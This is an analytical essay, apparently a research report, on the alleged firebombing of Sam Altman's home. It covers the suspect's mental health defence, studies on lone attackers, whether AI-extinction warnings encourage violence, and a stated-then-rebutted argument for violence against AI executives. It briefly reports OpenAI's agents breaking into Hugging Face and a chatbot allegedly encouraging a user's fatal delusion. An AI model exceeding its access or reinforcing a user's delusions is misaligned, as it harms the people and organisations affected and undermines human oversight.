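A defendant charged with attempted murder can receive diversion. A judge granted it to Dharmesh Patel, a doctor accused of driving his family off a cliff near San Francisco, and by July 2026 a judge had dismissed the attempted murder charges against him. Ward has not explained why she was not asking for diversion. One plausible reason is that a judge may refuse it to a defendant who is likely to commit one of the most serious felonies, and Judge Kenneth Wine had already found Moreno-Gama dangerous when he denied bail. Diversion in the state case also would not end the federal case.

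Competence to stand trial depends on a defendant's present mental state. Defendants must be able to understand the charges against them (Aspinwall, 2025, *For People Mentally Unfit For Trial, Waits For Treatment Get Longer*) and help their lawyers. Delusions do not automatically make someone incompetent. In April 2026, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit upheld a finding of competence, relying partly on evidence that the defendant could work with a lawyer even if he had been delusional.

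Conversely, a person can become too ill for court long after the alleged crime. In December 2025 a judge suspended the case against Suri Dao, one of the two Zizians charged over the 2022 attack on the landlord Curtis Lind. The evidence concerned Dao's condition three years after the attack. A nurse testified that Dao had lost 32 pounds in jail since September. An expert for the defence reported catatonia and anorexia and referred to schizoaffective disorder without making a full diagnosis, while the prosecutor insisted that Dao was competent (Courthouse News' *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns*).

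In March 2026 a federal judge ordered a competency evaluation for Jack LaSota, whom the authorities call the Zizians' leader, CP24 (2026) reported. Her lawyer had cited her rambling at an earlier hearing, according to The Baltimore Banner. Two defendants' fitness for court in 2025 and 2026 is poor evidence of what several people were thinking between 2022 and early 2025, and it doesn't support a City Journal commentator's guess that "general psychosis" might explain the killings.

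Insanity does concern the defendant's mental state at the time of the act, but the test is narrow. A defendant in California must prove that a mental disorder left them unable to understand what they were doing, or unable to tell right from wrong. Many severely ill people fail this test, because someone can hear voices and still know that firebombing a house is wrong. Believing that an attack would save humanity would not be enough on its own either, since courts apply society's standard of right and wrong, not the defendant's. Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote about urging others to "commit crimes", which suggests that he knew the attack would be a crime.

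His illness could matter more to the charge of attempted murder itself. Jurors may consider evidence of a mental disorder when they decide whether a defendant actually formed the intent to kill. Ward could argue that he did not, which would fit her claim that he had no desire to harm anyone. If the jury agreed, it would have ruled on his intent but not on his motive.

A defendant's choices can also keep evidence of illness out of court. *The Case for Selective Inclusion of Incriminating Statements in Competency Reports* notes that delusional defendants may reject a viable insanity defence or insist that their delusions justified what they did. In 1998, Theodore Kaczynski fought his lawyers to keep them from presenting him as mentally ill. A court-appointed psychiatrist had provisionally diagnosed him with paranoid schizophrenia but found him competent. He pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed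 the diagnosis. If Moreno-Gama never pleads insanity, that will not be evidence that he was mentally well.

### Kirchner's state of mind

Information about Kirchner comes from friends and fellow campaigners, who have described him as under strain. He often talked about the possibility that AI would kill his sister. Wynd Kaufmyn said that he had "the weight of the world on his shoulders", and another campaigner sometimes urged him to calm down and take a breath.

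His last known week began with a disagreement over how to word publicity for a demonstration. He became so upset that the meeting fell apart, and that evening he allegedly punched a man. The next morning he was apologetic, according to the man, but still exasperated by how slowly the movement was going.

A quick swing from rage to remorse could come from illness, exhaustion, or ordinary bad temper after a humiliating argument. Stop AI warned that he might be a danger to himself or others, but this was a fear about what he might do, and the people who raised it had no reported clinical training. The evidence of distress is fairly good, but nobody has published a diagnosis or any record of treatment.

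He was still missing in July 2026, so he may never supply better evidence. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that Kaufmyn asked him over the livestream of a press conference before her trial to get in touch.

### How common is mental illness among lone attackers?

Corner and Gill (2015), in *A False Dichotomy?*, compared 119 lone-actor terrorists with 119 members of terrorist groups. They found signs of mental illness in 31.9 percent of the lone actors and 3.4 percent of the group members, so the odds were 13.5 times higher for lone actors. Lone actors with a mental illness were also more likely than the other lone actors to have been under recent or long-standing stress.

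The figure of 13.5 compares lone attackers with members of terrorist groups, not with ordinary people. Terrorist groups have good reasons to turn away recruits who seem unstable, which would push their rate of mental illness well below the general public's. Corner and Gill also relied mainly on public sources such as news reports. Journalists look hard for an illness when a man attacks strangers alone, and his lawyers may claim he has one, but the study would have missed any disorder that went unreported.

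Corner, Gill and Mason (2016) later looked at particular disorders among 153 lone-actor terrorists and found schizophrenia in 8.5 percent, compared with around 1 percent of the general population. This is better evidence that severe illness matters, although it rests on 13 cases.

The FBI's 2019 study of lone offenders covered 52 people who carried out or attempted attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015, and found formal psychiatric diagnoses in only a minority. In the bureau's 2018 study of 63 active shooters (people who kill or try to kill in a public place), the rate of mental illness depended heavily on how it was defined. Investigators could confirm a diagnosis for 25 percent of the shooters, and a psychotic disorder for three of them, but 62 percent had visibly struggled with their mental health in the year before the attack.

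Newer reviews cover terrorists of every kind, and their averages are lower. Gill, Clemmow and colleagues (2021) reviewed 25 studies in which the rate of mental health problems ranged from 0 to 57 percent. Where the sample size was known, 14.4 percent of 1,705 people had a confirmed diagnosis. Sarma, Carthy and Cox (2022) pooled samples totaling 13,648 people and estimated that 17.4 percent had a diagnosed mental disorder at some point in their lives. They concluded that the evidence does not support the idea that terrorists have more mental health difficulties than the general population. Most people in these samples belonged to groups, so the rate could still be higher among people who act alone.

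According to everything published so far, Moreno-Gama allegedly acted alone, so the studies of lone actors are the relevant ones. They make his lawyers' claim plausible even without his records, but they cannot establish it, because even in Corner and Gill's sample two-thirds of the lone actors had no known mental illness.

### Why most ill people are not dangerous

Mental illness can be common among attackers even though very few ill people attack. On the polling figures discussed earlier, 5.4 million Americans think extinction from AI is likely and rank AI among their most important issues, and there has been one attack among them. If schizophrenia were as common in this group as in the rest of the population, about 54,000 of them would have it. If people with schizophrenia commit 8.5 percent of lone attacks, the rate among those 54,000 is about one attack per 635,000 people. That is roughly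 nine times the rate for everyone else in the group, but treating any one of them as a threat would still almost certainly be a mistake.

Evidence on ordinary violence supports the same conclusion. Fazel, Gulati and colleagues (2009) combined 20 studies of 18,423 people with schizophrenia and other psychoses. About 0.3 percent had committed a homicide, compared with 0.02 percent of the general population. The relative difference is large, but about 997 out of every 1,000 had killed nobody. Much of the extra risk of violence was among people who also misused drugs or alcohol. Nothing published about Moreno-Gama mentions either.

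Ward has also called her client autistic. Autism is a developmental condition present from early childhood, not a form of psychosis, so it cannot explain a sudden crisis at age 20. In the largest relevant study, Heeramun, Magnusson and colleagues (2017) followed 295,734 young people in Stockholm, of whom 5,739 were autistic. After accounting for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and conduct disorder, which often occur alongside autism, they found that autistic people without an intellectual disability were no more likely than people without autism to have a conviction for a violent crime. Before that adjustment, they were about 39 percent more likely to have one.

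Corner, Gill and Mason found autism in 3.3 percent of their lone-actor terrorists, or five people, and considered that high. But it is almost the same as the rate among American eight-year-olds, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now estimates at about one in 31. Recorded rates are lower among adults, partly because doctors missed many autistic people in childhood. Some autistic people develop very intense interests, which at most might help explain why a person would think about one subject for two years. Intense interests are also common among scientists, and they do not explain violence.

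### Delusion or extreme belief?

Some forensic psychiatrists would classify certain attackers as neither psychotic nor entirely ordinary, but as holding an "extreme overvalued belief". Other people share such a belief, but the person holds it with rising intensity until it dominates their life. A delusion, by contrast, is usually private and often bizarre. Junior Tejeda, a murder defendant in New York, believed he was the subject of a government mind control project, and courts had twice found him incompetent because of this delusion.

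Rahman, Resnick and Harry (2016) developed the idea from the case of Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. The first pair of court psychiatrists diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia, partly because Breivik claimed to belong to an order of knights with authority over life and death. A second pair concluded that he was not psychotic, and the court agreed and convicted him. Rahman and his colleagues argued that the first pair had mistaken extreme political ideas for madness, since many people in far-right circles online held similar views.

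By this test, a fear of extinction from AI is not a delusion, because many researchers share it and can defend it. Moreno-Gama learned it from well-known public speakers and, by his own account, annoyed the people around him by talking about it. That is at least compatible with an overvalued belief, although only somebody who examined him could say whether the belief had come to dominate his life.

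The concept is disputed. The American Psychiatric Association's manual defines an "overvalued idea" as something that other members of a person's culture do not ordinarily accept, while Rahman's definition depends on other people accepting it. It is also harder to judge whether a person's culture accepts a belief when almost any belief has a community online, including the belief that the government controls people's minds. Critics can also object that the definition describes dedicated people in general. Someone who leaves a career to campaign against AI and thinks about little else has a belief that dominates their life, and a psychiatrist may call it extreme only after an attack.

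The two categories can also overlap in one person. A man might fear extinction for the same reasons as Hinton and separately become convinced that God had chosen him to prevent it. In his letter, Moreno-Gama told Altman to take survival as "a sign from the divine". This could reflect a religious delusion, but Ward told the bail hearing that Moreno-Gama had support from his church in Texas, and churchgoers often talk about signs from God without being ill. An examining psychiatrist would have to judge what he meant by the phrase.

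### Four possible links between illness and belief

Mental illness is the least likely explanation of Moreno-Gama's fear of extinction from AI. If illness had caused it, the fear should have appeared with his symptoms and made little sense without them. But he joined PauseAI's Discord forum in 2024, about two years before his reported visits to a psychiatrist began, and the argument he gave Mills is the standard one. Medical records showing that he had been ill since high school could change this conclusion. Illness might still have produced his belief that it was up to him to act and that others would follow, and the attack depended much more on that belief than on the fear.

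The belief may also have made an illness worse. Months of expecting everyone he loved to die could have disrupted his sleep and worn down a person already at risk of psychosis. The psychiatrist's notes from February and March would be the best evidence, especially if they record him talking about AI before he had any reason to prepare a defence. No such notes are public. His parents said in their statement that the crisis arose "recently", which is consistent with this, but they did not say what set it off.

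Corner and Gill's findings on stress make a combination of causes the most plausible general account. A person could bear an illness, a frightening belief or some ordinary trouble alone, but not all three together. To test this, investigators would need to know whether, for example, he was failing his classes, had lost friends or had stopped taking medication between January and April. Ward's public description of a hard-working student with a part-time job mentions no such trouble. The account's weakness is that it is hard to refute, since nearly everybody has some stress in any three months.

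Finally, illness could be mainly a legal argument. Ward has an obvious motive to make it, since she needs some answer to a written statement of intent to kill. The redactions in the report are another reason for suspicion. But she told a judge that treatment began in February, which prosecutors will be able to check, and a lawyer gains nothing from a lie that is certain to come out. If illness were purely a tactic, we might also expect her to have asked for diversion as soon as the diagnosis qualified, though she may have thought a judge would refuse.

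His response to treatment could help distinguish between some of these explanations. If he recovered from psychosis and no longer believed that AI threatened humanity, the illness was probably sustaining the belief. If he still feared AI but could no longer understand why he had thought an attack would help, the illness probably affected his decision to use violence. If he still held both beliefs, the case that illness was the cause would be weaker. A defendant has strong reasons to renounce his opinions before sentencing, so his doctor's notes would be better evidence than anything he says in court.

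The available evidence makes it reasonable to think that Moreno-Gama was ill, that he had sincerely feared human extinction before he became ill, and that the illness may have helped turn the fear into violence. Only his earlier fear of extinction has good support from outside the defence.

### Distress caused by fear of AI

There is little research on how many people suffer because they fear extinction from AI. Polls measure concern, which people can report without suffering. Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) asked 300 people in Saudi Arabia about existential anxiety over AI, and 96 percent reported a fear of death connected with it. Because nearly everyone reported this fear, the survey probably counted mild unease as well as suffering, and it could not establish whether AI had caused either.

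Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change. Of these, 59 percent were very or extremely worried about it, and more than 45 percent said their feelings about it affected their daily lives. If fear of AI works in a similar way, many people may be losing sleep or struggling to plan a future. Hardly any of the young people whose daily lives are affected by their feelings about climate change have attacked anybody.

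The accounts from inside Stop AI are anecdotal but specific, and the people harmed in them were the frightened activists themselves. One older member recalled falling into a deep depression years earlier, when people were indifferent to her protests against nuclear weapons. Guido Reichstadter, one of the group's founders, refused food outside Anthropic's headquarters for 30 days and said he stopped because his "body was beginning to shut down". Gazetteer SF reported that he was at times close to tears at a press conference outside City Hall in 2026.

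### Delusions that chatbots reinforce

Reports of "AI psychosis" concern a different problem, in which a person loses touch with reality during long conversations with a chatbot. Allan Brooks told reporters that he had no history of mental illness before his conversations with ChatGPT led him into a false belief. When he confronted the chatbot, it eventually replied that none of it was real. Another man, James, recognised himself in Brooks's story while still convinced he had to rescue his own chatbot (Michigan Public (2026)).

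The father of Jonathan Gavalas is suing Google over his son's death. He claims that Google's chatbot, Gemini, encouraged his son's delusion that he would join it by dying. Google has answered that Gemini referred Gavalas to a crisis line several times, according to Court Watch. No court has ruled on whether the chatbot was responsible.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often chatbot use contributes to mental illness. Fortune (2025) quotes Sam Altman's remark that "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states" could have serious problems. He gave 0.1 percent of a billion users, or a million people, to illustrate how small shares add up, not as a measurement. The people affected or their families reported many of the individual cases, and it is hard to know whether a person would have become ill without the chatbot. 404 Media found so little guidance on how to talk to a friend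 in this state that its reporter asked mental health experts.

In these cases, people became attached to chatbots. James wanted to save his, and Gavalas allegedly wanted to be with his. Moreno-Gama and Kirchner instead wanted companies to stop building more powerful systems. Counting both kinds of case together would make fear of extinction seem much more closely linked to psychosis than the evidence supports.

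A chatbot could still influence someone already frightened of extinction, if he spent night after night talking to it and it agreed with everything he wrote. Moreno-Gama traced his fear to videos by human speakers, and the published accounts of his case mention no long conversations with a chatbot about extinction or violence. Logs of any such conversations would be dated, so they could help establish when his thinking changed.

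## Do public warnings of extinction make violence more likely?

Public warnings of extinction probably make violence slightly more likely, because they can give a reason and a target to a few people already inclined towards it. Nobody has measured the effect, and the closest experiments used much milder language than "AI will kill us all". The wording probably matters, since a speaker can estimate the odds of extinction without accusing anybody.

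If Daniel Moreno-Gama had never heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction, he would probably not have targeted Sam Altman's home. But nobody can know whether he would have found another cause instead.

### The case against apocalyptic language

*Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) makes the most general case that warnings of extinction encourage violence. Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk and become more willing to support extreme acts. For example, the Islamic State used a vision of the end times to create urgency and excuse brutality, and white supremacist "accelerationists" use violence to hasten the collapse of the present system.

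Both comparisons are loose, because those groups welcome the end they predict, while people who fear extinction from AI want to prevent it. Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of American adults, or roughly 100 million people, said they were living in the end times. Hardly any of them have attacked anyone because of that belief.

Other critics have focused on Stop AI. A City Journal commentator wrote that the group and its co-founder Sam Kirchner together supplied the "near-exact conditions necessary to create a righteous assassin". The commentator argued that Kirchner was a disaffected young man fixated on violence, and that the movement gave his fixation a moral purpose. At one protest, a person dressed as a robot with OpenAI's logo pretended to shoot a handcuffed man in the head. But the commentator credited Stop AI with alerting the police.

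Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, made a similar argument in Techdirt. In December 2024, 11 months before Kirchner disappeared, she had asked on Twitter whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber". She deserves some credit for worrying about the right group. But Kirchner is not known to have attacked anyone at an AI company, and we can't use one partly successful warning to separate the effect of the group's language from that of his own troubles.

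Altman addressed the subject on the afternoon of the attack in a blog post that TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes at length. "Words have power too," he wrote. Someone had told him that an "incendiary" article about him, published a few days earlier, made things more dangerous for him at a time of great anxiety about AI. He had dismissed the idea, but now thought he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives".

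The article was a New Yorker investigation based on more than a hundred interviews. According to The Verge, it found that many people who had worked with Altman distrusted him. It probably didn't prompt the attack, because prosecutors say the suspect had been planning for weeks. It was also mainly about Altman's character, so even if it had played a part, that would be poor evidence that warnings of extinction make violence more likely.

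Altman called fear and anxiety about AI "justified" and said that much of the criticism came from "sincere concern about the incredibly high stakes", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman’s house*. He asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" while the debate went on, but he did not ask them to stop warning about AI.

### The case for warning anyway

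People who warn of extinction answer that a person should give a sincere and possibly true warning even if a listener might misuse it. On this view, an engineer who finds cracks in a bridge should report them even if an angry commuter might then attack the builder. The public needs the information to decide what to do, and withholding it would not remove the danger.

This defence depends on the warning being sincere and having some basis. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that favour it. If he were right, the defence would fail for Anthropic. But two warnings from people who have worked there do little to promote the company. Jacob Coxon gave up his job to issue his, and Evan Hubinger, who stayed, wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

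Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (quoted in The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*). Other experts may find that much too high, but people would want to hear such a warning from someone who had studied the evidence.

The defence covers what a speaker believes but doesn't excuse every way of expressing it. Some people who fear extinction accept this. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, from the audio version of his newsletter (DWAtV Podcast), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says that some worried people need to address their rhetoric, and also urges them to speak the truth.

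People who warn of extinction disagree with their critics about what counts as violent rhetoric. After the attack, the AI engineer John Alioto debated Liron Shapira, who argues on his show that AI may kill everyone. Alioto said that Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME, which discussed destroying rogue data centres to enforce a treaty, was violent rhetoric that had helped create the current situation. Shapira replied that he and others warn of an urgent risk of extinction but do not call for lawless violence.

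PauseAI makes a stronger claim, that organised campaigning prevents violence. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says the alternative to peaceful movements is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Moreno-Gama's case is a weak test of this claim. He spent two years on PauseAI's public forum and still allegedly attacked Altman's home, but he never attended an event or took part in a campaign, so he got little of the company and restraint that PauseAI thinks would help.

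Some campaigners also argue that critics make violence more likely by saying the movement is bound to turn violent. Critics sometimes say that anyone who truly believed extinction was coming would already be bombing AI companies. They mean this as a reason to doubt the belief, but a frightened young man could take it as a reason to prove his sincerity. The essay *If you really believed X, you would do violence about it* replies that people who absorb the whole set of ideas mostly do nothing drastic.

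Studies of earlier movements give the campaigners' view some support, because isolation and the use of force by police seem to have made several of those movements more extreme. But a hostile article is much milder than police force, and nobody has tested whether such articles have any effect. The Lowy Institute describes PauseAI and Stop AI as expressions of genuine public concern. The distinction between these groups and violent extremists is worth keeping because it is accurate, whether or not blurring it causes violence.

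### What company leaders have said

Even if campaigners stopped warning that AI might kill everyone, the public would still have heard it from the people building AI, who have been saying so for more than a decade. Elon Musk spoke of "summoning the demon" in 2014, and in 2015 Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* collects these remarks and asks what de-escalating the rhetoric could mean when the executives are more convinced than ever that superhuman systems are coming.

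Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence at the Royal Military College of Canada, puts much of the blame on company leaders. At an event in July 2026, he criticised their "AI evangelism", the message that the technology will change everything and that nobody can stop it. He said it can make vulnerable people desperate, according to The National's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026). John Naughton wrote in Memex's *Tech bros beware* (2026) that technology leaders "only have themselves to blame" for the hostility they face.

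Veilleux-Lepage's argument also applies to other predictions about AI. A worker who hears that AI will inevitably take his job, for example, may despair without ever thinking about extinction. The argument therefore helps explain violence that extinction warnings cannot. The National reports that, according to the US Department of Justice, opposition to AI data centres was one motive behind a foiled plan to attack a sporting event at the White House in June 2026.

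A warning from an AI executive may have an especially strong effect on someone who fears extinction. It is more believable than a campaigner's because it seems to go against the speaker's interests, and it comes from the person the listener will hold responsible. If the executive adds that the technology is inevitable, the listener may conclude that voting and protesting are pointless. Platformer notes that OpenAI has lobbied against a Californian safety bill and for a weaker AI Act in the European Union, which could encourage the same conclusion.

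This account is plausible, but Veilleux-Lepage bases it on expert judgement, and none of the speakers whose videos frightened Moreno-Gama runs a frontier AI company. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, has accepted part of the criticism. A week after the attack, Fortune reported that he thought AI companies "need to do a much better job" of talking about AI.

### Four kinds of speech

"Rhetoric" can mean giving a probability of extinction, saying that little time is left to prevent it, calling named people murderers, or urging violence. These could have quite different effects.

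Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent, a figure quoted in PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*. No experiment seems to have tested whether hearing such a number changes anyone's attitude to violence. The tiny rate of violence among people who fear extinction from AI is fairly reassuring. But a warning that reaches millions of people could still push one or two of them to violence without measurably changing survey results.

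A short deadline for extinction could be more dangerous because it weakens the threat of punishment. Kirchner was talking about blocking doors when he said a criminal record didn't matter, but a person who expects to die within three years has just as little reason to fear 20 years in prison. City Journal reports that Stop AI described its aim on its website as preventing human extinction "in 1-3 years". Moreno-Gama wrote, "We are close to midnight, it’s time to actually act," according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*.

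No experiment has tested whether deadlines lead to violence either, but Coxon's widely read post of September 2026, which gave an end-of-decade deadline, allows a crude natural test. In late October, Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) reported that a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had identified two attacks on people connected with AI or data centres, both in April. If a widely shared deadline quickly produced attacks, some might have appeared by the time of the report, but six weeks is a short time and the researchers may have finished counting before the post.

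Calling named people murderers can make violence against them seem justified, because most people think it is right to use force against someone who is trying to kill others. Stop AI said its protests were meant to slow OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth". Its account also called Oliver Habryka a "pro-extinction murderer", though he runs LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed the dangers of AI for years.

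The closest research to accusations of this kind is on dehumanisation. People who see their political opponents as less than human are more likely to support violence against them than equally aggressive people who don't. But anger could cause both attitudes, and calling someone a murderer doesn't deny that they are human, so the finding applies only loosely. Support for violence in such research is also low. PsyPost's *New study uncovers psychological roots of partisan violence in the United States* reports average scores of about 7 to 11 percent for general approval of political violence across three studies.

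Open calls for violence are rare among well-known campaigners. The closest documented remark is from Stop AI co-founder Guido Reichstadter, who wrote in September 2024 that if people treated AI developers with precaution in proportion to the danger, many "would have a bullet put through their head". He phrased this as a hypothetical, and his own protests have been blockades and a hunger strike, but a reader who knew nothing about him could have taken the remark as permission for violence.

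Praise for past violence may have a similar effect, and there is some evidence for this. Dolan (2026), in *The “folk hero” narrative surrounding Luigi Mangione increased Democrats’ support for violence*, describes a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* which found that Mangione's arrest over the Thompson killing increased Democrats' support for violence against Republicans. If this is right, approval of one killing can increase support for violence against people unconnected to it. However, the effect of the arrest is hard to isolate because everyone in the country lived through the same events, which came soon after a presidential election. The study also measured only opinions.

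### Kalmoe's experiments on violent metaphors

The best experiments on violent political language come from Nathan Kalmoe, a political scientist who ran three before the 2010 US midterm elections. He showed people the text of advertisements for candidates to the House of Representatives and changed only a few words. In one version a candidate would "fight hard" to fix the economy, and in the other "work hard". The samples were 412 adults, 512 adults and 384 college students (Wadley 2011, *Violent political rhetoric fuels violent attitudes*).

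Participants then said whether they agreed with statements about violence against politicians, including that the worst politicians should get a brick through their window and that "a few well-aimed bullets" could fix some problems. Kalmoe's Good Authority article *A surprising number of Americans endorse violence against the government. Here’s why* (2015) reports that between 5 and 14 percent agreed with each violent statement in the two national surveys.

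The violent wording increased support for violence mainly among people already aggressive in everyday life, especially young adults. In the second experiment, it had no significant effect on anyone else. Kalmoe writes that the metaphors "multiply" support among aggressive citizens, which describes a relative increase within a small part of the population. In the surveys, support also differed by 32 percentage points between people with the most and the least aggressive personalities, but this difference is not the effect of the wording.

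Careless answers, the flaw that Westwood and colleagues found in other polls, could have exaggerated that difference. They are less of a problem for Kalmoe's main result because he assigned the wording at random, so careless respondents should have been about equally common in both groups.

The small number of young, aggressive participants is a bigger problem. If a third of the 512 adults in the second experiment were young and a third of those were aggressive, fewer than 30 such people would have read each version. Kalmoe found much the same pattern in all three experiments, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the estimate of the effect's size is still imprecise.

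The experiments apply only indirectly to warnings about AI. The advertisements used mild metaphors and attacked nobody, so a direct accusation of murder might have a much stronger effect. A calm estimate that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone contains no violent metaphors, and Kalmoe's results give no particular reason to worry about it. He measured attitudes and did not test whether anyone became more likely to act. The most useful finding may be that the same words affected people differently, so the reactions of calm colleagues are a poor guide to how an angry 20-year-old will react.

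### Stochastic terrorism

Some writers describe this kind of influence as "stochastic terrorism", in which a speaker (the "stochastic terrorist") uses mass media to demonise a target until some unknown listener attacks it. The usual definition comes from a pseudonymous 2011 blog post, which describes the violence as "statistically predictable but individually unpredictable".

*Stochastic terrorism* (Angove, 2024) discusses Byron Williams, whom police stopped in 2010 on his way to attack the Tides Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union. Williams said that some of his beliefs about the two organizations came from the Fox News presenter Glenn Beck, who had attacked the Tides Foundation on air 29 times in 18 months.

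Scholars disagree about whether stochastic terrorism requires the speaker to intend violence. In *Stochastic Terrorism and Incitement to Violence*, Molly Amman and J. Reid Meloy include speakers ranging from the naive to those who hope someone will attack. Angove thinks so broad a definition would cover too many people. In 2012 Floyd Corkins tried to carry out a mass killing at the Family Research Council, which the Southern Poverty Law Center had listed as an anti-gay group. If neither intent nor truth matters, the Center committed a kind of terrorism by listing the council. A scientist who named the companies most responsible for climate change would also have committed it if a reader then attacked one of them.

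Angove's solution is to count only speech that demonises its target falsely or misleadingly. Under that rule, an accurate warning about AI would not qualify even if a listener acted on it. The label is therefore of little use in settling the dispute over extinction, because people would first have to agree on whether the danger is real. It is more useful for judging accusations such as calling OpenAI's executives murderers, which is misleading whatever the true level of risk because no published evidence suggests that they want anyone to die.

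The claim that the violence is "statistically predictable" is very hard to test. A proper test would predict the number of attacks in advance and compare people who heard the speech with similar people who did not. Writers usually start with an attack and look back for a speaker who might have inspired it. Almost any attacker has listened to somebody, so they will nearly always find one.

Attacks on AI developers are also too rare for good statistics. Suppose warnings doubled the average number of attacks from one a year to two. Even without the warnings, about a quarter of years would see two or more attacks by chance. Researchers would need around nine years of records to have a four in five chance of detecting the doubling, even if they already knew the rate without warnings. The technology and much else would change over that time, so researchers could not confidently attribute the increase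 to the warnings.

### What a speaker can change

Abrams advises AI leaders to be open about risks but to base what they say "on facts and not fear". This advice is hard to follow for speakers who believe the facts are frightening. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone cannot honestly imply otherwise, but can still choose metaphors carefully, avoid guessing at other people's motives, and tell listeners what they can lawfully do.

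Fighting language is the easiest thing for campaigners to give up, because they can replace "fight" with "work" without hiding anything. Giving it up may even help a peaceful campaign. Kalmoe (2017) found that aggressive metaphors made committed supporters with aggressive personalities more likely to take part in politics and gentler ones less likely. A group that relies on such language may slowly lose gentle volunteers and gain aggressive ones.

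People who warn of extinction also have some reason to always mention a lawful way to help prevent it. In Kalmoe's 2010 surveys, people who doubted that elections make the government pay attention were 12 points more supportive of political violence than those with the most confidence in elections. This is a correlation, and hearing about a petition may not restore anyone's confidence. PauseAI says it pairs its warnings with "a vision of hope" and believes that a pause is achievable. A more pessimistic speaker cannot honestly promise success, but can say which law or treaty would help.

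Suppose a campaigner says, "OpenAI's executives are trying to murder eight billion people." The campaigner has no evidence of that intent and could instead say, "OpenAI's executives are building a technology that could kill everyone, and I want the law to stop them." This version still blames the executives for the danger, but it drops the claim about intent and calls for legal action. An angry listener would still learn whom to be angry with, but removing the company's name would make it harder to hold anyone to account.

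A campaigner might say, "We have three years left before AI kills us all." A softer version is, "Companies could build an AI that kills everyone within three years, and a treaty could prevent it." This is more accurate than the original if the campaigner thinks the odds are about even. A campaigner who is nearly certain would be hiding that belief by saying "could", and would have to say instead, "I expect companies to build an AI that kills everyone, perhaps within three years, unless governments stop them." This is honest and points to a remedy, but a listener who has given up on governments will hear almost the same deadline as in the original.

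Researchers could test both pairs of sentences with Kalmoe's method, by showing each version to a random half of a sample and asking about specific acts of violence. If one person in nine is both young and aggressive, the study would need about 3,600 participants to put 200 such people in each half.

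## If the danger were real, would violence be justified or would it work?

A person could be right that AI will probably kill everyone and still be wrong to attack the people building it. There is no good evidence that an attack would reduce the danger, and there are fairly good reasons to expect it to make things worse. The argument for violence still deserves a fair statement:

1. Advanced AI is likely to kill everyone unless somebody stops its development.
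2. Particular people, such as the heads of frontier AI companies, are knowingly causing that danger.
3. Lawful ways of stopping them have failed.
4. Violence against them would make extinction less likely.
5. People may use violence to defend others from a deadly threat if it would work and nothing milder would.

The conclusion is that violence against these people is permissible.

Few people other than strict pacifists would reject the last premise outright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes broad agreement that killing in defense of oneself or others is sometimes morally and legally permissible. The closest published argument, Arridge's *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?* (2023), is about climate change. Arridge argues that companies which culpably and wrongly cause climate change make themselves liable to defensive harm, so activists have some justification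 for destroying their property if doing so is effective and proportionate. Other considerations can still outweigh that justification. He doesn't defend attacks on people, and justifying the killing of an executive would require a much stronger argument.

### Danger, blame and lawful alternatives

Doubts about whether extinction is likely do little to weaken the argument for drastic measures, since even a one in ten chance that everyone dies would justify them if they worked. Lawfare calls the central thesis of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares unproven because it depends on three open questions. Geoffrey Hinton estimates the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, which would make it unlikely.

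Defensive force against the executives would not violate their rights if they were liable to it, but philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable. Kimberly Ferzan thinks the person must be blameworthy. Jeff McMahan thinks it can be enough to be morally responsible for the threat, like a careful driver who knows that driving is risky and whose car goes out of control. Executives who have said that AI might kill everyone can hardly claim they didn't know the risk. Some of them would answer that they are building it more safely than their rivals would, which might justify their work if true. The case for liability is weaker for the investors and board members on the list that Daniel Moreno-Gama allegedly carried, and a security guard or an executive's child is not liable at all.

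Killing someone who is partly to blame for a danger also doesn't necessarily prevent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a villain who holds a victim down in a bath while 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water. A hundred litres are enough to drown the victim. It seems plausible that the victim is permitted to kill one helper if that is the only way to escape. But if killing one helper did not free the victim, the other 109 would still pour in enough water. An executive at one of several competing companies is much more like the helper in this second case, because killing the executive would not stop the other companies.

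The claim that lawful means have failed is premature. Senator Bernie Sanders has a bill to ban superintelligence, and leading chief executives support pacing AI development. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky recalls telling the backers of a proposed national halt to new data centres that an AI built abroad could kill people just as easily. They later added limits on exporting AI chips to the proposal. He also points out that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop nuclear weapons from spreading, yet governments slowed the spread by agreement.

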